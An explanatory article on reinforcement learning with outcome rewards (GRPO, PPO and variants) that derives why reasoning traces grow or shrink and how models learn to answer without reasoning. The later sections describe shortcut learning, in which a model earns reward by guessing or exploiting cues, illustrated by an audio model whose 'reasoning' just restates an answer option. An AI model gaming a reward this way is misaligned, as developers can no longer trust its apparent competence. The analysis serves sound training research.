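# Shortcut reasoning in language models trained by reinforcement learning on final answers

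## How models are trained on final answers

Reinforcement learning on final answers teaches a language model to solve problems whose solutions a computer can check. The model attempts each problem several times, a program marks the final answers right or wrong, and an update to the model's parameters makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. Mathematics and programming suit the method best, because a program can compare a number with the known solution or run code against tests. *Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls it the standard paradigm for training language models on reasoning tasks after their initial training on text.

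The method does not prescribe how the model should reach its answer, so the model may learn shortcut reasoning, which produces rewarded answers on the training data but does not solve the task in general. One form is length collapse, in which the written reasoning shrinks so far that the model drops steps it needs. Another is format overfitting, in which the model's gains come from matching the layout of the training task and vanish when the layout changes.

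### The reasoning trace and the rewards

A completion is one full response to a prompt. In a reasoning model, it consists of a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, followed by a final answer. Completion length is measured in tokens, the words and word fragments that the model produces one at a time. The length of the trace matters because each new token depends on the tokens before it, so the model can use intermediate results it has already written down.

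An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, and is usually 1 or 0. The Chinese company DeepSeek used such a reward in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model had to put a mathematical answer in a specified place, such as a box, so that a simple rule could find it and compare it with the solution. DeepSeek gave equal weight to a format reward, which depends only on layout. The model earned it by enclosing its reasoning in a pair of tags. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) omits the format reward, arguing that such rewards can hinder exploration. Even without one, the outcome reward usually still imposes some layout requirement, because a correct answer scores zero if the checking program cannot find it.

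The alternative is to score each step of the reasoning. DeepSeek decided against trained reward models for reasoning tasks because, in large-scale training, the model being trained tends to find ways to score well with them without doing the task well. A rule that compares two numbers is harder to exploit, but it checks much less. In an example from Han and colleagues, the problem is to count the three-digit integers that have an odd number of even digits, and the correct answer is 450. The model's solution counts 325 integers with exactly one even digit instead of 350, and 125 with three even digits instead of 100, so the two mistakes cancel. The solution then tries to verify the total by another method, gets 400, and gives 450 anyway. It still receives the full outcome reward.

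### One step of GRPO

The best-known algorithm for this kind of training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second model of similar size to estimate how well a response is likely to score. GRPO replaces that estimate with the average score of several completions for the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) lists Qwen 3, OLMo 3 and Magistral among the models trained with GRPO or a modified form of it. Other laboratories prefer similar algorithms, and *Recent reasoning research*, an article in the Interconnects newsletter, argues that the differences between these algorithms are small.

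A step starts with a prompt, for which the current model samples a group of completions. Sampling involves chance, so the completions differ, and some may be right where others are wrong. The reward function gives each completion a score. GRPO then converts the scores into advantages:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of completion $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards of all $G$ completions in the group. The advantage $A_i$ is how many standard deviations the completion's reward lies above or below the group's average.

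In a group of eight completions with six correct, and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.75. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.433. Each correct completion has an advantage of 0.25 / 0.433 = +0.577, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.75 / 0.433 = −1.732. The eight advantages sum to zero. If only two of the eight were correct, each correct completion would have an advantage of +1.732 and each wrong one −0.577. The rarer result in a group always has the larger advantage per completion in absolute value.

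Every token of a completion receives the same advantage, whether or not it helped lead to the answer. In the example, a correct completion with a 500-token derivation gets +0.577 on every token, including those in any false start, and so does a correct completion that is only a guess.

When all eight completions are correct, or all eight are wrong, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing about the task from such a group, whether any correct answers came from careful derivations or lucky guesses. Developers often remove these groups. *Reasoning Curriculum* keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation of a software library for this training, lists the share of groups whose rewards are all equal among the logged metrics.

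A format reward can change these advantages. If all eight completions follow the layout, each reward rises by the same amount and the advantages stay the same. If all eight answers are wrong but six completions follow the layout, the advantages are again +0.577 for those six and −1.732 for the other two, and the update depends only on layout.

With the advantages in hand, GRPO adjusts the model's parameters so as to increase the following objective:

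$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{S_1+\dots+S_G}{G}\right],\qquad S_i=\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \bar\rho_{i,t}A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big)$$

- $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over prompts and over the groups sampled for them.
- $S_i$ is the contribution of completion $i$, averaged over its tokens. $L_i$ is the completion's length in tokens, and $t$ is the position of a token within it.
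- $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability that the model now gives to token $t$ of completion $i$, divided by the probability it gave that token when it sampled the completion.
- $\bar\rho_{i,t}$ is the same ratio after clipping: a value below $1-\varepsilon$ or above $1+\varepsilon$ is replaced by that bound. The developer chooses $\varepsilon$.
- $D_{i,t}$ estimates how far the model has moved from a reference model at that token, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

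The objective rises when tokens with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens with a negative advantage become less probable. Clipping removes the incentive to make large changes to a token's probability based on one batch. If the developer makes a single update per batch, as DeepSeek did in *DeepSeekMath*, $\rho_{i,t}$ equals 1 during the update and clipping has no effect. The factor $1/L_i$ gives tokens in long completions less weight than tokens in short ones. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this length bias as minor in GRPO itself.

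The term $\beta D_{i,t}$ is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The reference is normally the model as it was at the start of training. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence at each token as

$$D_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_\theta$ are the probabilities that the reference model and the current model give to the token. The estimate is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. If the current model finds a token twice as probable as the reference did, $D_{i,t}$ is about 0.19. With the coefficient in *DeepSeekMath*, 0.04, the charge comes to 0.008, and with the one in *DeepSeek-R1*, 0.001, to 0.0002. Both are small beside an advantage of 0.577, though the charge grows as the model drifts. Many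 developers now omit the penalty altogether: Hugging Face sets $\beta$ to zero by default, and Wang and colleagues report that OLMo 3 and Magistral train without it.

Settings vary a good deal between projects that all use GRPO:

| | *DeepSeekMath* | *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero model | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions per prompt | 64 | 16 | 12 |
| Source of the reward | Trained reward model | Rules for answer and format | Automatic check of the answer |
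| KL coefficient β | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Longest completion, in tokens | 1,024 | 32,768, later 65,536 | 4,096 |

A completion that reaches the length limit before giving an answer almost always scores zero, even if its reasoning was sound.

### Longer and shorter reasoning

*DeepSeek-R1*, which appeared in January 2025, led people to expect responses to grow longer during training on final answers. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a base model, which had learned only to continue text, and skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked examples. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's average response grew steadily longer, and its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces came to include more checking, reflection and attempts at alternative approaches. DeepSeek attributed the growth in length to the model's own adaptation, but the length limit also mattered.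 When the company doubled the limit at step 8,200, both length and accuracy jumped.

Completions have often grown longer in later runs too. Han and colleagues saw this in much smaller models and interpreted it as a sign of deeper reasoning. Yet the GRPO objective contains no term that favours length. By their own analysis, it pushes towards longer completions only when the correct completions in a group are longer than the wrong ones, and towards shorter ones when the correct completions are shorter.

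Length does fall in some runs, and the fall can mean different things. It is harmless when the model only removes padding, such as repeated calculations and second thoughts about a result that was already established. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) shows responses to the same prompt from a model trained with plain GRPO and from one trained with a modified reward that discourages excess length. The first model repeats itself at length, while the second keeps the logical structure of the solution and leaves out most of the recalculation. The researchers selected these examples, which illustrate the removal of padding but don't show how common it is.

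Padding can also disappear when the reward does not depend on length. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) studies looped language models, which process their internal state repeatedly before producing a token. Spreading the credit for a correct answer over those internal passes led to substantially shorter responses than GRPO did. The paper suggests that the model was doing less redundant checking. But some of the work may have moved from the written response into the internal passes, and response length alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

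The model may also lose steps it needs. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) describes using GRPO to further train a model that could already reason at length. The reward depended only on correctness, but completions were limited to about 4,000 tokens. Average length dropped sharply and then kept falling, while accuracy became erratic and later declined. Many of the completions that scored zero contained no logical error and had only reached the token limit. Because every token in a completion shares one advantage, the training also penalised the sound intermediate steps in these completions. The paper gives this as a plausible cause of the decline.

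Finally, a shortcut may replace the reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about sound recordings. Under plain GRPO, with rewards for the answer and the layout, its reasoning shrank to almost nothing. They point out that such a reward lets a model choose the correct option without attending to the audio. The model gets its answers by some method other than a shortened derivation, and that method may work only as long as new questions resemble the training questions.

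A training run can shorten a model's reasoning without harm at first, then shorten it so much that quality falls. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommendation model that writes queries and used a median of 52 tokens of reasoning before training. GRPO with a reward for quality alone raised the median to 62 tokens and the quality score from 65.5% to 73.2%. Another run added a length penalty that applied whether or not the query was good. Early in that run, the model used 6 tokens of reasoning and still scored 72.8%. As training continued, the share of outputs with any explicit reasoning fell from 72.0% to 0.2%, and quality fell to 64.8%, below its level before training.

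Average length alone does not show which of these changes has occurred. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), one training variant produced trajectories 40.8% shorter than those of plain GRPO but performed worse in the evaluation. The paper does not attribute the result to a particular behaviour, because average length reflects changes in redundancy, checking and success rate together.

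This raises three questions. Why does training with a reward that doesn't depend on length sometimes shrink the reasoning to almost nothing? How can someone watching a training run tell whether the model is taking a shortcut or reasoning more efficiently? And does the model do better on tasks held out of training when developers constrain the length of the trace, its content, or the model's drift from its starting point?

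## How the training rule shortens reasoning

Training on an outcome reward can change how much a model writes, even though the reward does not depend on length. Each update makes some completions more probable and others less. If the correct completions happen to be shorter, the model learns to write less. This can happen even when the training data offer no shortcut.

### Length and correctness within a group

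Han and colleagues derive the size of this effect in an appendix to *Cliff*, which otherwise concerns a method for crediting reasoning up to its first mistake. A model stops writing when it produces an end-of-text token. Making that token more probable shortens completions, and making an ordinary token more probable at a point where the model might have stopped lengthens them. A completion of $L_i$ tokens contains $L_i-1$ ordinary tokens and one end-of-text token, all with the same advantage $A_i$. Han and colleagues add up the pressure towards continuing, subtract the pressure towards stopping, and call the result the length mass, $\Phi$:

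$$\Phi=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[(L_i-1)A_i-A_i\big]=\sum_{i=1}^{N}A_iL_i-2\sum_{i=1}^{N}A_i=\sum_{i=1}^{N}A_iL_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of completions in the group. The last step holds because the advantages in a group sum to zero.

Now suppose that the reward is 1 or 0 and that a share $\mu$ of the group is correct. The standard deviation is then $\sigma=\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$, each correct completion has the advantage $(1-\mu)/\sigma$, and each wrong one has $-\mu/\sigma$. Writing $L_{\text{cor}}$ and $L_{\text{inc}}$ for the mean lengths of correct and incorrect completions gives

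$$\Phi=N\mu\,\frac{1-\mu}{\sigma}\,L_{\text{cor}}-N(1-\mu)\,\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\,L_{\text{inc}}=N\sigma\,(L_{\text{cor}}-L_{\text{inc}})$$

If the six correct completions in the earlier group of eight average 120 tokens and the two wrong ones average 200, the correct ones contribute 6 × 0.577 × 120 = 416 and the wrong ones 2 × (−1.732) × 200 = −693, for a length mass of about −277. The formula gives the same result, 8 × 0.433 × (120 − 200) ≈ −277. The minus sign means pressure towards shorter completions. If the two lengths were swapped, the length mass would be +277. With the original lengths, it would be −320 if four of the eight were correct, −212 if seven were, and zero if all eight were.

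GRPO therefore amplifies any link between length and correctness already in the samples, whether or not the link is causal. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a toy model trained with GRPO, in which a hidden quality determines the reward and a second trait is only correlated with that quality. With the same reward function throughout, the trait spread when its correlation with reward was positive and declined when it was negative. The paper tracks these changes with the Price equation, which biologists use to relate the change in a trait's average to the covariance between the trait and reproductive success. Dividing the length mass by $N$ gives the analogous covariance between length and advantage.

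In many models that link is negative. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, compared the average length of correct and wrong responses from four models on three benchmarks, and the correct ones were shorter in all twelve comparisons. Their figures for two mathematics benchmarks, in tokens, are:

| Model | MATH500, correct | MATH500, wrong | AIME 2024, correct | AIME 2024, wrong |
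|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 3,518 | 11,519 | 7,462 | 14,269 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3,204 | 10,436 | 6,953 | 14,576 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 477 | 815 | 779 | 989 |
| Phi-4 | 529 | 1,107 | 932 | 1,333 |

These averages pool responses to different problems. Hard problems tend to produce both longer responses and more mistakes, which would create a gap even if length and correctness were unrelated within each problem. GRPO compares only responses to the same prompt, so the gap relevant to training may be much smaller than the one in the table.

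The link between shorter reasoning and higher reward can also come from a model's earlier training. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) rewarded each reasoning trace by the log-probability that the model then gave to the reference answer. Traces became shorter early in training. According to the paper, the base model had learned without such traces, so at first it predicted answers better after a short one. This produced a negative correlation between length and reward, which was absent when the reward was the probability itself instead of its logarithm.

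The length mass measures pressure on the end-of-text token and predicts length only approximately. It weights all ordinary tokens equally, although a model could plausibly have stopped at only a few of those positions. It also does not account for how an update that favours one completion changes the probability of others, because all completions share the same parameters. *IAPO* (2026), which proposes a more efficient alternative to GRPO, proves a relation that does account for this. For a small change in the parameters, expected length rises or falls according to the covariance between a completion's length and the resulting change in its log-probability. The length mass would agree with that relation if each completion's log-probability rose in proportion to its advantage, which shared parameters do not guarantee.

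Some changes to a model's parameters affect its output far more than others of the same size, and a gradient step moves further along these steep directions. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) gives these directions more weight when measuring the covariance between length and reward. On competition mathematics and on logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, the unweighted covariance within prompts was negative, which predicted shorter outputs, but the weighted version correctly predicted that outputs would grow early in training. With a prompt for a direct answer of at most 32 tokens, both versions predicted shorter outputs, and outputs fell to 8.0 tokens by the fifth step.

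### Dividing the loss by length

The derivation of the length mass assumes that every token in a group has equal weight, as in Han and colleagues' training code, which averages over all the tokens in a group. The original GRPO objective instead divides each completion's contribution by its length, the factor $1/L_i$ in the formula for $S_i$. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) was the first to show that this reinforces short correct answers most strongly and penalises long wrong ones least. A correct answer of 120 tokens in the example gets 0.577 / 120 = 0.0048 per token, while one of 240 tokens gets half that. A wrong answer of 200 tokens gets −0.0087 per token, while one of 2,000 tokens gets −0.00087.

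Fatemi and colleagues object that this account overlooks the sum over tokens, which has more terms in a longer completion. At the moment of sampling, each correct completion in the example contributes 0.577 to the objective whatever its length. They argue instead that the update lowers the probability of stopping where the completion ended if the advantage is negative, and raises it if the advantage is positive. They also compare two correct completions that start with different tokens. If the two first tokens are otherwise alike, the one that leads to the shorter completion gets the larger gradient, because dividing by length reduces the other's gradient more.

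The second argument supports Liu and colleagues' conclusion about correct answers. A long and a short completion may contribute the same total, but the model chooses between them one token at a time, and the shorter one gets the stronger push at the point where they diverge. The first argument is about a single completion. Across a group in which all tokens have equal weight, the pushes on the end-of-text tokens cancel because the advantages sum to zero.

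With division by length they no longer cancel. Repeating Han and colleagues' count with a weight of $1/L_i$ on each token gives

$$\Phi'=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{(L_i-1)A_i-A_i}{L_i}=-2\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{A_i}{L_i}=-2N\sigma\,(h_{\text{cor}}-h_{\text{inc}})$$

where $h_{\text{cor}}$ and $h_{\text{inc}}$ are the averages of $1/L$ over the correct and incorrect completions. Very short completions dominate such averages. Suppose that five of the six correct completions have 220 tokens and the sixth has 20, while both wrong ones have 160. The correct completions are longer on average, at 187 tokens, and with equal weights the length mass is +92. With division by length the sign is negative, because $h_{\text{cor}}$ is 0.0121 and $h_{\text{inc}}$ only 0.0063. One short correct answer, possibly a guess, is enough to turn the pressure around. Had it also been 220 tokens long, both counts would favour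 lengthening.

Liu and colleagues' remedy, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens, instead of by the response's length. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never solves. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with each method. Length and reward rose together in both runs, but under plain GRPO the responses kept growing after the reward began to level off. Under Dr. GRPO they did not, and wrong answers on the evaluation benchmarks were substantially shorter. The original rule therefore caused some of the growth in length that others had attributed to deeper reasoning.

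Dr. GRPO removes the bias but not the amplification. In the group of eight, completions with an advantage of +0.25 are 120 tokens long and those with an advantage of −0.75 are 200 tokens long. The sum of advantage times length is therefore −120, which still favours shorter completions.

A measurement in *R²PO* (2026) fits the prediction about wrong answers. After 100 steps of GRPO, a model's correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems still averaged 212 tokens, while its wrong answers had grown from an average of 281 tokens to 295. The test covered only 100 problems, so the 14-token increase may be due to chance.

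The same division appears in PPO, the older algorithm. Liu and colleagues examined five open-source implementations and found that all of them divided the loss by response length, which the PPO objective does not call for. Fatemi and colleagues analyse the effect. PPO has a parameter, $\lambda$, that controls how far the final reward reaches back along the completion. At a typical setting of 0.95, the credit or blame across all tokens sums to about $20R$, where $R$ is the gap between the reward and the value predicted by PPO's second model. Averaged over $T$ tokens, this is roughly $20R/T$. If $R$ is −0.5, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets −0.01 per token and one of 10,000 tokens gets −0.001, so the longer wrong answer has the smaller loss. For a correct answer, $R$ is positive and the shorter answer has the lower loss.

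Fatemi and colleagues used this to shorten the responses of two reasoning models. They trained the models with PPO on eight mathematics problems that the models could solve at least sometimes, and the reward had no term for length. The smaller model's average response length across four benchmarks fell from 6,848 tokens to 3,119, and its average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%. But the whole gain came from multiple-choice science questions, on which accuracy rose from 40.6% to 53.1%, while accuracy on the three mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.2 to 3.2 percentage points. The researchers had also picked checkpoints that combined short responses with reasonable accuracy.

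### How accuracy and clipping change the balance

Dividing by length favors short correct answers and penalizes long wrong answers less than short ones. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* concludes that the first effect dominates when most completions are correct, so responses get shorter, and that the second dominates when most are wrong, so they get longer.

In GRPO itself, however, credit and blame balance at any accuracy because the advantages in a group always sum to zero. Accuracy changes the size of the length mass but cannot by itself change its sign, so the paper treats the bias as minor in GRPO. Accuracy can steer length in this way only if something else upsets the balance.

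*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) argues that training with GRPO on correct samples alone should favour shorter responses, while training on wrong samples alone should favour longer ones. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) offers some evidence from a simpler fine-tuning method, which produced longer outputs when it learned from both correct and incorrect responses than from correct ones alone.

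Clipping can also upset the balance. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) is a variant of GRPO that computes one probability ratio for each completion instead of one for each token. It also clips whole completions, which removes them from the update. Commonly used clipping bounds remove more wrong completions than correct ones, so correct completions dominate the update and little offsets the preference for short correct answers.

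The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that answers questions about images, once with GRPO and once with GSPO, keeping everything else the same. Responses became longer under GRPO and much shorter under GSPO. When the researchers added harder mathematics problems to the training data, responses grew under GSPO too. They suggest that these problems require more complex reasoning, which makes longer answers more likely to earn the reward.

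Their method, LUSPO, multiplies each completion's loss by its length, which cancels the division by length. A 7-billion-parameter text model averaged 3,940 tokens per response with LUSPO and 2,611 with GSPO, and its average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 41.3% with LUSPO and 37.3% with GSPO. For a 30-billion-parameter model, response lengths were 11,014 tokens with LUSPO and 6,757 with GSPO, and accuracy on two years of the AIME competition was 80.0% and 68.0%, respectively.

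The evidence that short responses cause poor results is weaker for the image model. After its responses collapsed in length under GSPO, it averaged 43.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 44.0% under GRPO, 45.6% under LUSPO and 39.2% before this training. It also averaged 43.6% after the GSPO run with the added mathematics problems, in which responses grew longer. The two GSPO runs used different data, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of length, but the collapse does not seem to have lowered the model's scores much.

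### Completions that run out of room

A limit on completion length can create a negative correlation between length and correctness where none existed. Suppose all eight completions in a group contain sound reasoning, but six finish in 3,000 tokens and the other two need 5,000. With a generous limit, all eight are correct, every advantage is zero, and the group has no effect. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the two long completions are cut off before giving an answer and score zero. The length mass becomes 8 × 0.433 × (3,000 − 4,096), or about −3,800. The two truncated completions have no end-of-text token, which changes the total by only 7. The limit therefore acts like a length penalty, even though the reward still depends only on correctness.

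*Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* isolates this effect. The researchers started with DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, which its developers had already trained on mathematics with limits that rose from about 8,000 tokens to 24,000. They trained it for another 500 steps on about 40,000 problems from the same dataset, using plain GRPO with eight completions per prompt and a limit of about 4,000 tokens. To estimate how often this limit would make a correct response fail, they took responses of up to 8,000 tokens from the starting model, cut them at 4,000 and graded them again. About 29% of the correct responses now failed, most of them because they had lost only the boxed answer or the last steps of a correct derivation.

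The results before and after the extra training were as follows. The first five benchmarks cover mathematics, and the last three cover graduate-level science, law school admission questions and general knowledge.

| Benchmark | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 6,755 | 5,282 | 33.75% | 38.75% |
| AIME 2025 | 6,444 | 4,812 | 26.88% | 25.42% |
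| MATH | 2,809 | 1,976 | 86.36% | 85.09% |
| AMC | 4,761 | 3,395 | 67.62% | 71.69% |
| OlympiadBench | 4,824 | 3,411 | 47.23% | 47.09% |
| **Mathematics average** | 5,118 | 3,775 | 52.37% | 53.61% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4,860 | 1,515 | 35.70% | 32.48% |
| LSAT | 6,934 | 5,025 | 28.64% | 28.45% |
| MMLU | 1,454 | 950 | 47.99% | 48.73% |
| **General average** | 4,416 | 2,496 | 37.44% | 36.55% |

The mathematics responses became 26% shorter, and the average score rose slightly. Two features of the evaluation inflate that score. The researchers chose the checkpoint using AIME 2024, the benchmark with the largest gain. The average over the other four mathematics benchmarks rose by only 0.3 points. The evaluation also cut responses off at about 8,000 tokens. The starting model averaged 6,755 tokens on AIME 2024, so many of its responses probably hit that limit, and a model that writes less would score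 higher simply by finishing more often.

On the general benchmarks, almost all of the accuracy loss was on GPQA-Diamond, where responses became 69% shorter and accuracy fell by 3.2 points. The training data contained no questions of this kind, but the pressure to write less evidently carried over to them and affected them more strongly than the mathematics problems.

These results also come from one small model, one length limit, and a selected checkpoint in a run whose accuracy eventually declined. The entropy of the model's output, a measure of how varied its choices are, dropped rapidly, which the researchers interpret as a collapse of exploration. Still, plain GRPO shortened mathematics responses more than two of the three compared methods that were designed to shorten responses and trained under the same limit. Some of the shortening credited to deliberate length control may therefore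 come from the limit.

Truncation often occurs together with other causes of shortening. *Shorter but not Worse* (2025) kept easy problems in the training set, on the theory that they would restrain length. At the start of training, more than 15% of completions hit the 16,000-token limit. Average length then fell steadily, possibly because of the easy problems, the limit or both. The shortest completions grew longer, so the model seems to have shortened its longest responses without abandoning reasoning.

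### When the same rule lengthens reasoning

The length mass is positive when the correct completions in a group are the longer ones. This is most likely when problems need many steps, the model sometimes solves them, and the length limit leaves room for the solution. R1-Zero was trained under such conditions. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* describes excessive length as the usual tendency of plain GRPO.

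Training on harder data often makes responses longer. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) describes an implicit bias towards longer responses on a hard training set, which lasts until the model solves most of the questions. It attributes the bias to the combination of more wrong completions and the division by length. Because credit and blame balance within each group, a simpler explanation may be that short attempts at hard problems usually fail.

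Difficulty alone doesn't determine whether responses get longer or shorter, though. Fatemi and colleagues trained a reasoning model on three sets of four AIME problems, which it initially solved in 37.5%, 25% and 16% of attempts. Responses got shorter as accuracy rose on all three sets, with both PPO and GRPO. The model already wrote very long responses, and its incorrect responses to AIME problems were about twice as long as its correct ones.

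PPO and GRPO differ in how they treat problems that the model never solves. In PPO, every attempt at such a problem gets negative feedback, and dividing by length makes the penalty smaller for longer attempts. Fatemi and colleagues trained a model with PPO on four olympiad problems that it had failed in every sample, and the loss fell as responses grew longer. In GRPO, if every attempt in a group fails, all the advantages are zero, so the group does not push the model towards longer responses. *NGRPO* (Nan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes this by adding an imaginary correct completion when computing a group's average. In a group of eight wrong completions, each then gets an advantage of about −0.35. Since the NGRPO objective still divides by length, it should favour longer attempts on unsolved problems.

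Fatemi and colleagues also ran plain GRPO on four unsolvable problems, and the model quickly converged on outputs of fewer than 80 tokens. With all advantages at zero, only the KL penalty remained, and they suggest that short responses incur less of it. This explanation is incomplete because the GRPO objective averages the penalty over tokens, so a shorter response does not automatically incur a smaller one, and the penalty is zero for a model that has not moved from its starting point. The collapse is less relevant to the many current runs that omit the penalty or discard groups without a correct answer.

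The choice of algorithm also doesn't reliably predict whether responses will get longer or shorter. In a pilot study in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026), responses levelled off under GRPO and kept growing, though very slowly, under GSPO. By contrast, the image model's responses grew under GRPO and collapsed under GSPO.

Lengthening also requires the model to produce some longer completions. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* notes that a trait absent from every sampled output can neither spread nor decline, however useful it might be. If every completion for a prompt is equally short, $L_{\text{cor}}$ equals $L_{\text{inc}}$ and the length mass is zero, so the rule does nothing to restore longer reasoning. Recovery then depends on whether the model occasionally produces a longer attempt and whether that attempt earns more reward. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General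 LLM Reasoning*, traces recovered from an early decline in length on tasks with checkable answers. On the other tasks, they fell to about 10 tokens, including formatting, and stayed there.

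## How a model learns to answer without reasoning

A longer attempt earns more reward only if its reasoning makes a correct answer more likely. Sometimes it doesn't, because the model may be able to guess the answer, copy it from a hint, or predict it from a statistical cue such as the wording of the options. When such direct answers are right as often as reasoned ones, an outcome reward does not favor reasoning over answering directly.

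### From a few lucky guesses to a habit

Suppose that a share $q$ of the completions for a question are direct answers, which are correct with probability $a_d$. The rest contain reasoning and are correct with probability $a_r$. The average reward in a large group is then $qa_d+(1-q)a_r$, and a direct answer beats that average by $(1-q)(a_d-a_r)$. Over the whole group, the advantages of the direct answers add up to about

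$$T=N\,q(1-q)\,\frac{a_d-a_r}{\sigma}$$

where $N$ is the number of completions and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of their rewards. The advantages of the reasoned completions add up to $-T$. Real completions don't fall into two fixed types, but the simplification shows that the direction of the pressure depends only on which kind of answer is right more often.

Suppose a group of eight completions has two direct answers and six reasoned ones, and three of the reasoned ones are correct. If both direct answers are also correct, each correct completion has an advantage of +0.775 and each wrong one −1.291. The direct answers then total +1.55 and the reasoned ones −1.55, so the update favours answering directly, even though both direct answers may have been lucky guesses. If both had been wrong, the totals would have been reversed. This luck averages out over many groups, so the updates will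 on balance favour reasoning that is right half the time over blind guessing among four options, which is right a quarter of the time.

A trend needs a steadier difference between direct and reasoned answers, and on some questions reasoning adds very little. On an easy question, both kinds of answer are always right, so every advantage is zero. On a question beyond the model's ability, both kinds are guesses, so small handicaps can determine which kind scores higher. A reasoned completion can reach the length limit, omit a closing tag, or introduce a false detail that leads to the wrong option. Yu and colleagues note that extra reasoning raises the risk of hallucination on questions about sound that require only accurate perception. If direct answers are right 52% of the time and reasoned ones 50%, $T$ is only about 0.06 in the group above, but its expected value has the same sign in every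 batch.

The process can then reinforce itself. Each correct direct answer makes the model more likely to choose that option for that question, so the model learns whatever features of the question predict the answer, and its direct answers improve. As direct answers become more common, the model gets less training on reasoning. Once all eight completions are direct answers, training on that group can no longer favour reasoning, even on a question where reasoning would help. A habit the model learns on easy questions can also spread to hard ones, because the model uses the same parameters for both.

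These steps are an inference from the training rule, and no study has traced them one by one in a large model. In the formula, the factor $q(1-q)$ is small while direct answers are rare and largest when they make up half the group, which suggests that length should hold steady at first and then fall quickly.

### Questions about sound

The length curve in Yu and colleagues' main experiment has roughly that shape. They trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that accepts sound as well as text, on multiple-choice questions from a dataset about videos. They extracted the soundtracks and replaced the word "video" in the questions with "audio", which gave 40,176 examples. Training lasted 400 steps with a batch size of 8. If the batch size counts questions, training used only about 3,200 of them. The model produced eight completions per question, each of up to 1,024 tokens. A correct answer earned a reward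 of 0.9, and putting the reasoning and the answer in the required tags earned another 0.1.

With this reward alone, average response length stayed level briefly, then fell to almost nothing by the end of training. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 did not prevent the decline. The format reward did not prevent it either, because a single sentence between the tags earns that reward.

One published response shows how little reasoning remained. The model was asked why an uncle in a recording says his last line. Its entire reasoning was that he says it because he wants to explain that he is imitating Superman, which is just the question followed by the text of option A. The correct answer is option B, that the uncle has mistaken his nephew's correction of the impression for praise.

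Yu and colleagues' remedy, AudioRubrics, rewards the reasoning as well. A stronger model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, listens to each recording and writes five yes-or-no criteria for a good response to that question, such as naming the sound that settles it or ruling out a particular wrong option. During training, the same model compares the eight completions, proposes up to three new criteria, and judges every completion on all of them. The method drops any criterion on which all eight completions get the same verdict, because it can't affect their advantages. It keeps at most five of the others, and the judge gives them weights that add up to 1. The full reward is

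$$R=0.9\,R_{\text{acc}}+0.1\,R_{\text{fmt}}+0.5\,R_{\text{rub}}+0.15\left(1-\frac{\ell}{256}\right)$$

where $R_{\text{acc}}$ and $R_{\text{fmt}}$ are 1 or 0 for the answer and the layout, $R_{\text{rub}}$ is the total weight of the criteria that the completion meets, and $\ell$ is the length of its reasoning in tokens.

The rubric term matters most when completions are equally correct. Under the original reward, a correct 20-token guess and a correct 150-token explanation both earn 1.0. Under the full reward, the guess earns about 1.14 if it meets none of the criteria, and the explanation earns 1.56 if it meets them all. Training can therefore still favour reasoning when every answer in a group is correct. A correct guess still earns far more than a well-supported wrong answer, which earns at most about 0.66 at 150 tokens.

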